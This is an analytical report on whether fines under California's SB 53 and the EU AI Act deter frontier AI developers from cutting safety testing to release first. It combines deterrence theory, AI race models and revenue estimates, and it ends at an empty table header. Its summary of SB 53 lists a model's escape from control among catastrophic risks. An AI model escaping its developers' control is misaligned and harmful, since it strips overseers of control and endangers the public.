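# Penalties in frontier AI testing laws and the incentive to release first

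## How a penalty deters, and what frontier testing laws require

Frontier AI testing laws require developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to check those models for dangerous capabilities, publish how they manage the risk, and tell the government about serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act has imposed such duties since 2 August 2025. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

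A developer that breaks a frontier AI testing law risks a fine, but it may also benefit, mostly by saving time. Testing can delay a release, and a rival may get to market first. The resulting pressure to cut or shorten safety work is called the race incentive. A fine counteracts this incentive only if the developer expects to lose more by breaking the law than it gains by releasing early.

### What a developer must do

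SB 53 covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This document sets out the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how the developer assesses models against those thresholds, and what it does when a model crosses one. The statute does not prescribe any particular test. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control.

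When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It must also send that office regular summaries of the risks of using its models internally, and it may not make materially false statements about any of this.

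The European rules specify the testing more directly. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as set out in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the Act's term for the most capable models that can do many different tasks) must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks across the Union, and report without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission about such models. The Commission can formally demand documents or answers through a request for information.

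Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 sets up a licensing system, in which a regulator must approve each product before anyone may sell it, as drug regulators do with new medicines. SB 53 requires the developer to publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the developer can put out the report and the model on the same morning, without an official having to read the report first. Article 55 places duties on the provider, but the provider doesn't need the Commission's consent to release a model.

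Singer and colleagues call the Californian approach "trust but verify" and trace it to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management, and government bodies check their claims. This avoids fixing rules that would soon be outdated, and careful developers don't have to wait for a regulator's approval. But it makes violations harder to see. Anyone can notice a developer selling a model without a required licence, whereas a release by a developer that skipped half of its promised tests looks the same from outside as a lawful one. The company decides whether to release, and the state can respond only afterwards.

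### The expected penalty

The economic theory of deterrence starts with Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an article that the Chicago economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in some other way. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, and differ in the costs and benefits they face. If an offence brings income Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing f, and the probability of conviction is p, then the expected utility is:

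p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − pf, so the offence pays when the gain exceeds p times the fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) use the same condition in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the literature that followed Becker. They note that the gain can be the money a firm saves by not taking a precaution, such as installing pollution control equipment. A firm that skips a safety test saves money in the same way.

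A company usually has more at stake than the fine, so the condition for deterring it needs extra terms:

p × (F + W + R) > G

Here p is the chance that the violation leads to a sanction, F is the fine, W is the loss from an order to withdraw or change the model, R is the loss of reputation and customers, and G is the gain from the violation. The left side is the expected penalty, broadly defined. Using a single p is a simplification. Customers may leave when a newspaper reports an allegation, long before a court rules on it, so R can be more likely than F. W depends on whether the regulator has the power to order a withdrawal, and SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

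A frontier model may earn billions of dollars, but G, the developer's gain from breaking the law, is usually only part of that, because a developer that obeys the law still releases the model and earns most of the money. G consists of the extra profit from releasing weeks earlier, the profit from any customers permanently won by the earlier date, and the money saved by not running the tests. But if honest testing would have shown that the developer could not release the model at all, or only with its most lucrative abilities switched off, G includes all the profit that the developer would have lost. The developers with the most to gain from skipping a test may therefore be those that suspect their model would fail it.

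Suppose that G is $50 million, and set W and R aside for the moment. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even a developer certain to pay for one violation would come out $49 million ahead. The state would have to prove more than 50 separate violations every time to make the developer lose money. If the fine were instead 3% of annual revenue, a company with $20 billion in revenue would face a $600 million fine, and it would lose money on average once p exceeded 50/600, or about 8%.

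If the fine in the same calculation is $1 million and p is 10%, the condition holds only if W and R together exceed $499 million. That is possible for a company whose large customers care about safety, but then the customers would be deterring the company, and the law's main contribution would be to give them information.

### Why the fine should rise as the odds fall

Since most violators escape, a fine equal to the harm done is too low. Polinsky and Shavell show that if the probability of detection is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by that probability (h/p), because the expected fine then equals the harm. For a violation that does $10 million of damage and has a one-in-ten chance of detection, the best fine is $100 million.

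Unlike the inequality above, this formula makes the violator pay, on average, for the damage, so a violation can still go ahead if the gain is larger than the harm. A legislature that wants every developer to test, whatever the gain, needs a fine above G/p. For testing laws the two goals may require very different fines, because the harm from one skipped test is usually zero and occasionally enormous. If skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected harm is $10 million. At a one-in-ten chance of detection, the formula again gives a fine of $100 million, a hundred times California's cap. The one percentage point is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real figure, but the cap would be too low by this formula even if the real figure were fifty times smaller.

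Polinsky and Shavell also compare punishing the dangerous act with punishing the harm when it happens. In their example, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of a $10 million spill. With certain enforcement, a $1 million sanction for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million sanction for the spill, and the company is more likely to be able to pay it. Frontier testing laws mostly punish the act, so a developer owes the penalty for a missing report or broken promise whether or not anyone gets hurt. This is an advantage because no company could pay for the worst accidents these laws are meant to prevent.

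Enforcement costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so when offenders are risk-neutral, the state can save money by raising the fine and catching fewer people. A thinly staffed office could in principle deter as well as a large one if its fines were big enough. A low cap on fines removes that option. If the maximum fine F is less than the gain G, extra inspectors cannot make up the difference, because even an offender certain to be caught (p = 1) would still profit. But Polinsky and Shavell think some shortfall in deterrence is sensible, because catching the last few violators costs more than it is worth. A law is therefore not badly designed just because it fails to stop every violation.

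In practice, sanctions seem to fall far short of what the theory calls for, which is well above 100% of harm. Research on federal sentencing in the 1980s found that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm the corporations had caused. That figure leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the full burden was higher.

### Why p is below one

The probability in the formula is a product of several probabilities. Someone has to notice the violation, the evidence has to be good enough, officials have to decide to pursue it, and the penalty has to survive appeal. If the chances of these are 50%, 60%, 50% and 80%, the combined probability is only 12%. A $600 million fine then carries an expected penalty of $72 million, which is enough to outweigh a $50 million gain. Halving any one of the four chances would reduce the expected penalty to $36 million, which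 is less than the gain.

Violations are hard to detect because the evidence is inside the company. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must keep the redacted material for five years. The law's most useful provision for detection is probably its whistleblower protection. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for addressing safety risks who take well-founded concerns to the Attorney General, and it must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

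Violations are harder to prove when the standard is vague, and a developer that writes its own framework can word its commitments so loosely that they are difficult to break. SB 53 also excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Enforcement depends on political will too, because only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). If the office decides against a case, the probability of a civil penalty is zero.

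Clearing the guilty and fining the innocent both weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell multiply the expected fine by (1 − a − c), where a is the chance that an investigation clears a guilty party and c is the chance that it penalizes an innocent one. A developer that expects a fine even if it tests properly has less reason to test. With a $600 million fine, a 10% chance of investigation, a 15% chance of clearing the guilty and a 5% chance of fining the innocent, the effective deterrent falls from $60 million to $48 million.

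Settlements reduce the expected penalty a little further, because a company settles only when the deal costs it less than it expects a trial to cost. The state can offset this by threatening a larger sanction at trial, unless a cap prevents it.

Delay also weakens a fine's deterrent effect. An early release starts to earn profit at once, while the fine may come after years of investigation and appeal. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a $600 million fine paid in five years is equivalent to about $373 million today, and the break-even probability rises from about 8% to about 13%. The 12% chance in the example above would therefore deter a developer that pays at once but not one that pays in five years.

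The duty to report incidents has its own weakness because it relies on companies to turn themselves in. Polinsky and Shavell suggest a lower fine for violators who confess. If a violator who stays silent faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, the expected fine is $100, so a $99 fine for confessing makes confession cheaper and barely weakens deterrence. SB 53 has no explicit discount of this kind, and an incident report may even give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its own framework.

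### Where the theory stops working

A fine cannot take more than the violator has. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that even the largest possible fine deters too little when h/p, the harm divided by the probability of detection, exceeds a firm's wealth. This limit hardly matters for a $1 million penalty on a company with revenue above $500 million. It matters more for a developer that is quickly spending its investors' money and expects to fail unless it releases first, because it has little left to lose to a fine.

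The formula also treats a company as one person, but managers choose the release date and shareholders pay the fine, or customers do through higher prices. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch may have left by the time a case ends. In theory the company can pass the penalty on to whoever caused it, but dismissal and lost pay are limited punishments, so Polinsky and Shavell see a case for personal criminal liability even when the employer can afford the fine. SB 53's civil penalty applies only to the developer.

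Deterrence also depends on what developers believe p, the probability of a penalty, to be. These laws are new, so developers have few past cases to go on. A developer may overestimate the risk at first, so a weak law could work for a while, or it may not take the risk seriously until a regulator imposes a first large penalty. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, that holds for offenders who like risk. It is unclear whether AI companies do, and the number of cases a regulator brings could matter as much to them as the size of its fines.

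Many people obey the law even when they could expect to gain by breaking it. Polinsky and Shavell put the audit rate for American tax returns in 1995 at 1.7% and the usual penalty at 20% of the unpaid tax, so the expected cost of underpaying by a dollar was about two cents. If people considered only that expected cost, hardly anyone would pay tax that the government could collect only by auditing them. Becker allowed for this with a separate variable that includes law-abidingness. A developer's engineers may refuse to skip a test, or resign over it, without estimating p. But Polinsky and Shavell expect moral incentives to work reliably only where the gain from breaking a rule is small, as with cutting in line at a cinema. A large private gain can overwhelm them, so they would be much less reliable against a $50 million head start.

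## What a developer gains by releasing a model first

Most of G, the gain that a fine has to outweigh, comes from releasing early. Theorists have modelled how the wish to be first reduces safety and which features of a race make it dangerous. Their models do not give G in dollars, so an estimate has to start from the companies' revenue.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

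A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is high, and cutting corners mostly decides it when µ is low.

Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, with µ = 1 and e = 1, and both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, the chance that its project succeeds, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.008 to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the extra 0.01 risk of disaster in those cases subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains from the cut, and its rival has the same reason to make one. Both keep cutting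 until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain from a further cut equals the loss. Compared with total safety, each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is 50% instead of zero and each team's expected payoff is halved.

In general, the safety level settles at µ/(en) whenever that is below 1. With five teams, it falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom bears the extra risk it takes, while the reward for getting ahead stays the same.

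Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team's capability is public, the leader is only as cautious as its lead allows. In this example, if the second team is 0.3 behind, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. More teams usually mean more danger. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (µ = 10). Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is rarely weak.

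AI developers are close to the last row of the table, since they publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products. Laws that make developers publish summaries of their risk assessments help enforcement, but have the drawback that rivals may learn a little more from them.

The model has no fines, but they are easy to add. Suppose a team expects to pay a fine of k for each unit of safety it gives up, whether or not it wins, with k measured on the same scale as the prize. Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 then choose total safety only if k is at least 0.5, and five teams do so only if k is at least 0.8. The expected fine therefore has to be comparable in size to the prize and rise as more teams join.

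These teams may be more careful than real companies because, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, the model gives every firm, including the winner, a payoff of zero after a disaster. A company whose faulty AI mostly hurts strangers would have less reason to be careful.

Even a disaster that hits all developers may not restrain them. In standard investment theory, the risk of an expensive mistake is a reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting, and the players deploy early however large the possible catastrophe. A developer who waits will still suffer if a rival deploys carelessly, so waiting gives little protection. Only the violator pays a fine, so a fine can change a developer's decision even when it is tiny next to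 the shared catastrophe, provided that it is large next to the private gain from going first.

### When punishing the faster developer helps

Fines also do harm if they slow development that was worth the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors, studies when this happens. In its model, reaching supremacy in some field of AI takes W rounds of development. Safe developers pay for precautions each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move at a higher speed v, but run a risk r of a setback that wipes out their gains.

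In a simplified case, two developers compete for a prize so large that the cost of safety hardly matters. If both are safe, they share the prize after W rounds. If both are unsafe, they share it sooner and so earn v times as much per round, but each has a probability r of losing its share. Both do better on average by being unsafe as long as (1 − r) × v is above 1. If unsafe developers are 50% faster, v is 1.5 and this holds for any r below about 33%.

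A developer deciding alone makes a different calculation. Suppose it thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the faster developer takes the whole prize. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and gets it v times faster. If r is the risk from being unsafe, the developer gains more by being unsafe whenever 3 × (1 − r) × v is above 1. At the speed assumed here, that is any risk below 78%.

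Punishment helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, because developers then cut safety although all of them would gain from being careful. Below 33%, punishing the faster developers only slows progress, and above 78%, self-interest is enough to make developers careful. Han and his co-authors also found that when supremacy is many rounds away, the income and costs of each round matter more relative to the final prize.

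The 33% boundary comes from a model in which the unsafe developer bears its own setbacks, but most of the loss from a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 covers would fall on people outside the company. Counting their losses would make racing harmful at far smaller risks.

In later work, Han and his co-authors added rewards and punishments to the race. They found that punishment can slow unsafe developers but can also reduce innovation through over-regulation, and that rewarding safe developers avoids this problem in several scenarios. It is easier to see how a government would fine a developer than how it would reward one for testing properly, though it could offer faster access to public contracts.

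*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2023) models a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and private regulators check that developers meet them. If the government pays these regulators only for catching violations, they earn nothing while developers comply, so they have little reason to invest in better checks. Developers adjust to how closely they are being checked, and the chance of being caught could fall again after every period of compliance. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss a violation they should have found.

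### What two weeks are worth in revenue

In these models, there is a single prize and one winner. In the AI market, though, a developer that comes second one month can come first the next. The prize for releasing early is therefore the head-start value, the extra profit from having a model on sale some weeks sooner. The companies' revenue gives a rough way to estimate it.

AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. The figures below are all unaudited run rates.

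| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | over $20 billion |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion | – |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | – |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | – |
| August 2026 | – | over $40 billion |
| September 2026 | – | about $50 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | – |

Anthropic's figures for the end of 2025 and April come from a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). Its October figure comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* gives the May figure and OpenAI's figures for 2025 and August. The August figure comes from unnamed sources.

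The remaining two are in Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), which also shows how unreliable such numbers can be. Investors believed that OpenAI had reached $40 billion in August, heard that revenue had since grown by 70%, and estimated a run rate of about $70 billion. The real figure was about $50 billion. The investors had used Anthropic's method of calculation, which differs from OpenAI's.

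Booked revenue is lower than the run rate when a company is growing. Anthropic booked $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment research profile that cites the company's stock market prospectus. OpenAI booked $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report that cites an unnamed person. Quarterly figures are not normally audited, so these are probably unaudited too.

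Suppose that a delay of d weeks shifts a company's whole revenue curve by d weeks. Over the following year the company spends d extra weeks at its old level of revenue and loses d weeks at the higher level it would have reached by the end. The loss is therefore:

d × (weekly revenue at the end of the year − weekly revenue at the start)

When a company's annual revenue run rate grows from $65 billion to $100 billion, its weekly revenue rises by about $0.67 billion, from $1.25 billion to $1.92 billion. Delaying that growth by two weeks therefore costs about $1.35 billion in revenue.

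Anthropic has recently grown faster than this, with its revenue run rate rising from $65 billion to $81 billion in three months. A year at that pace would add $64 billion and make two weeks worth about $2.5 billion, but Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI added about $30 billion to its run rate in the first nine months of 2026, which made two weeks worth about $1.15 billion.

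### Why the head-start value is smaller than that

The formula counts revenue, but G is measured in profit. Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), which leaves about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after computing costs. On that basis, losing $1.35 billion in revenue means losing about $540 million in profit.

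The share of lost revenue that is lost profit could be higher than 40%. Some of the computing trains new models and would cost the same whether or not a release slipped. Anthropic also has large computing contracts that it must pay for no matter how much it uses. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, nearly all the lost revenue is lost profit. The profit from a head start is harder to estimate for OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of third-quarter revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

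The formula also credits all of a company's growth to the date of its latest release, which exaggerates the gain much more. During a delay, sales staff keep selling the older model and customers keep finding new uses for it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900. Better models must have caused some of that increase, but a company that had just begun to use AI for programming would probably have kept expanding its use even if the next model had arrived two weeks late.

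A lead also does not last long. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the median lead on it has lasted about seven weeks. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average. A developer that releases late therefore soon has another chance to lead.

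But a delay also does more damage when leads are short, because it uses up a larger share of the lead. If a rival's next release is already on its way, a two-week delay uses up more than a quarter of a seven-week lead, or all of it if the rival releases during the delay. A developer that fears this has a strong reason to hurry, even though it gains little by releasing first.

Many customers also buy from several developers at once. Vercel, a platform for software developers, routes its users' requests to many models. Open models handled 13% of the text on Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie, yet Anthropic took almost two-thirds of the spending. Cheap models took over much of the routine work, while customers kept paying Anthropic for the rest. This suggests that a new release more often changes how customers divide their work among models than which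 companies they pay.

### Evidence that customers follow the best model

Other evidence suggests that a head start is worth more. TechCentral.ie also reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Customers evidently move to new models quickly, but many were moving from an older Anthropic model, so the new releases partly replaced existing revenue.

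Anthropic charges mostly by use, and many of its customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), that is an average of about $43 million a week from each of the five. If a delay permanently sent one of them to a rival, Anthropic would lose more than $2 billion of revenue in a year, which would matter far more than the two lost weeks of sales.

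Early sales are also worth more because prices fall fast. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. That is a fall of about 7% every two weeks, so a developer that releases a model two weeks late can expect to sell the same abilities for that much less.

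The third quarter of 2026 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Anthropic's revenue growth fell to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter, while OpenAI's growth sped up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slowdown partly to its models being weaker than its rivals', and The Straits Times credited OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and AI agents.

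The slowdown gives a crude measure of what it costs to be behind. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. If it had risen by $6.8 billion again, third-quarter revenue would have been $1.4 billion higher, or about $110 million a week. Two weeks behind would therefore cost about $220 million in revenue and, at 40 cents of profit per dollar of revenue, about $90 million in profit. This estimate could be too high, because price cuts and a slow summer may explain part of the shortfall, or too low, because a company that had stayed ahead might have grown by more than $6.8 billion.

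Managers behave as if falling behind costs more than this. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents to improve ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). He gave up or postponed new revenue to catch up in quality. This is good evidence that the race incentive is strong, but weaker evidence about the size of G, since a chief executive can overreact.

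### Share sales and valuations

A company about to sell shares can also gain if an early release raises its share price. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and received about $79.4 billion from the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Each 1% on the share price was therefore worth about $0.8 billion in cash to the company, and it also made the founders' and employees' shares more valuable. If releasing a model two weeks earlier had raised the price by 1%, the gain would have exceeded the $540 million of profit calculated above.

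Investors seem to react to how a developer compares with its rivals. Hopes for Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion as its growth slowed, according to TechCentral.ie, and thezvi noted that prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4% on its third-quarter results. But the shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83, which took the company's value back to around $2 trillion, so one weak quarter did little lasting harm. The share price already reflects expected profits, so adding a fall in the share price to lost profits would count some of the same money twice. It makes most sense to treat a share sale as a special case, in which the gain from an early release can exceed the ordinary estimates for a few weeks. OpenAI, which is raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and has put off its listing until 2027, may be in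 that position next.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The three estimates below are for a two-week head start by a developer the size of Anthropic or OpenAI in late 2026. All start from the $1.35 billion revenue loss, but they differ in how much of the growth they attribute to the release date and how much of the revenue they count as profit.

| Estimate of G | Share of growth due to the release date | Share of revenue kept as profit | Value of two weeks |
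|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40% | about $50 million |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | about $250 million |
| High | 100% | 100% | about $1.35 billion |

Nobody has measured the share of growth that depends on the release date, so the 10% and the 50% are judgements. The $90 million from Anthropic's weak quarter lies between the low and middle estimates, which suggests the middle one is more likely too high than too low. The high estimate of $1.35 billion would be extreme for a company growing at the assumed rate, but less so for one growing as fast as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. At that pace, two weeks added about $2.5 billion in revenue, and the high estimate is a little over half of that.

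The figures grow roughly in proportion to the delay, so a four-week head start is worth about $100 million, $500 million or $2.7 billion. They cover only one year, and if a delay were never made up, the loss would keep growing with the company. Anthropic has a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to PYMNTS, and staying two weeks behind until then would cost it more than $4 billion in revenue. A single late release seems unlikely to cause such a lasting delay, because most of the revenue moves to newer models within six months.

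G also includes the money saved on tests and any large customers won permanently. G is far larger for a model that proper testing would have kept off the market, because the developer gains whatever the model earns beyond what its predecessor would have earned, for as long as the model is on sale.

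## The EU AI Act's fines for general-purpose model providers

Even the low estimate of a two-week head start's value, $50 million, is far above California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The EU ties its maximum fine to the company's revenue, so the fine can grow with the value of releasing first. Whether it is large enough to offset that value depends on whose revenue counts and from which year.

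### What the Commission can fine

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for providers with turnover below €500 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. The power applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026, changed much of the Act but left Article 101 as it was (European Parliament and Council, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*).

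The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- ignores a request for documents or information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as reducing a risk;
- refuses the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate.

Obstruction, such as missing the deadline for handing over a document, is much easier to prove than a skipped test. Experts can argue for years about whether an evaluation was state of the art. The same 3% cap applies to both offenses, so a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding the evidence. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires every request for information to mention the fines for a false answer, and a company remains responsible for what its lawyers write in reply.

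The rules behind the first ground are mainly in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 requires providers of every general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. This is mostly paperwork, and a company can do much of it while the model is still training. The incentive to release first mainly affects compliance with Article 55, which sets testing and reporting duties for models with systemic risk and requires providers to protect them against theft and attack.

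The Act's fines require intent or negligence, which makes a fine less likely but spares a provider that tested carefully and still missed a danger. Intent or negligence should be easy to prove when a company cut its tests to beat a rival, because somebody decided to do so and probably wrote it down. It is harder to prove when a company ran every test it had planned but the plan was inadequate.

### What sets the amount

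In setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 101 does not list the provider's gain or the chance of detection as factors, though in deterrence theory these two determine how large a fine must be to deter a violation. The Commission could still consider them when judging whether a fine is dissuasive.

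Considering an infringement's duration could even weaken deterrence. If a developer releases a model two weeks early and finishes the required tests afterward, it gets the full head start, but its infringement lasts only two weeks, which is an argument for a small fine. The Commission would have to respond that releasing an untested model is grave however short the infringement.

The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. The code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies that sign it commit to particular ways of meeting Articles 53 and 55. Article 101 does not specify whether a commitment should raise or lower the fine. Presumably a provider would get a lower fine for keeping its commitments but have little claim to a reduction if it broke them.

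A company that signs a code of practice can still be fined. A recital in the July 2026 amendments describes the codes as having "limited legal effect", with no presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. A provider can, however, use a code to show how it meets its duties if the Commission has assessed that code as adequate. Signing may make a company that cheats more likely to be punished, because a promise to run a specific evaluation is easier to check than a general duty to follow the state of the art. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it made no such promises, but it still has to comply with the Act.

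### From accusation to payment

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the procedure. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It may see the evidence, but only its outside lawyers and experts may see the confidential parts.

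The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period pauses while the case is before the EU Court of Justice. A company therefore cannot easily avoid a fine by dragging out the investigation.

The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk for the company. But it also postpones the final outcome, and a developer that expects to be much richer in a few years has reason to value the delay.

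### Models released before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's guide to the Act's dates. The July 2026 amendments did not change this grace period. It covers models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the cut-off.

The exemption matters little for the race, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. Its scope is less clear. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 treat later development based on the same large training run as part of the same model, not as a new one. On that reading, a company that kept improving a model it first sold in early 2025 could claim the exemption for the improved version. It could not do so for a model from a new large training run, and the exemption expires in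 August 2027 in any case.

### The cap for a laboratory and for a conglomerate

Anthropic sells almost nothing but AI. Its annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, by its own unaudited figure, but it had grown quickly all year, so its actual 2025 revenue must have been lower. Even at $9 billion, the cap would be $270 million. At half that revenue, probably closer to the truth, it would be $135 million.

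In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic booked $33.24 billion, a figure that is also probably unaudited. If the fourth quarter only equals the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the cap will rise to $1.5 billion. A cap based on 2025 revenue is less than a fifth of that, but the fine has to outweigh what the company can earn from a head start at its larger 2026 size.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $403 billion in revenue in 2025, according to its audited annual report. Its maximum fine is $12.1 billion, even though most of that revenue comes from advertising rather than AI model sales.

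The table gives the break-even probability, which is the head-start value divided by the cap. The estimates are for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, so applying them to Alphabet is an assumption.

| Turnover that sets the cap | Cap | Head start worth $50 million | Head start worth $250 million | Head start worth $1.35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
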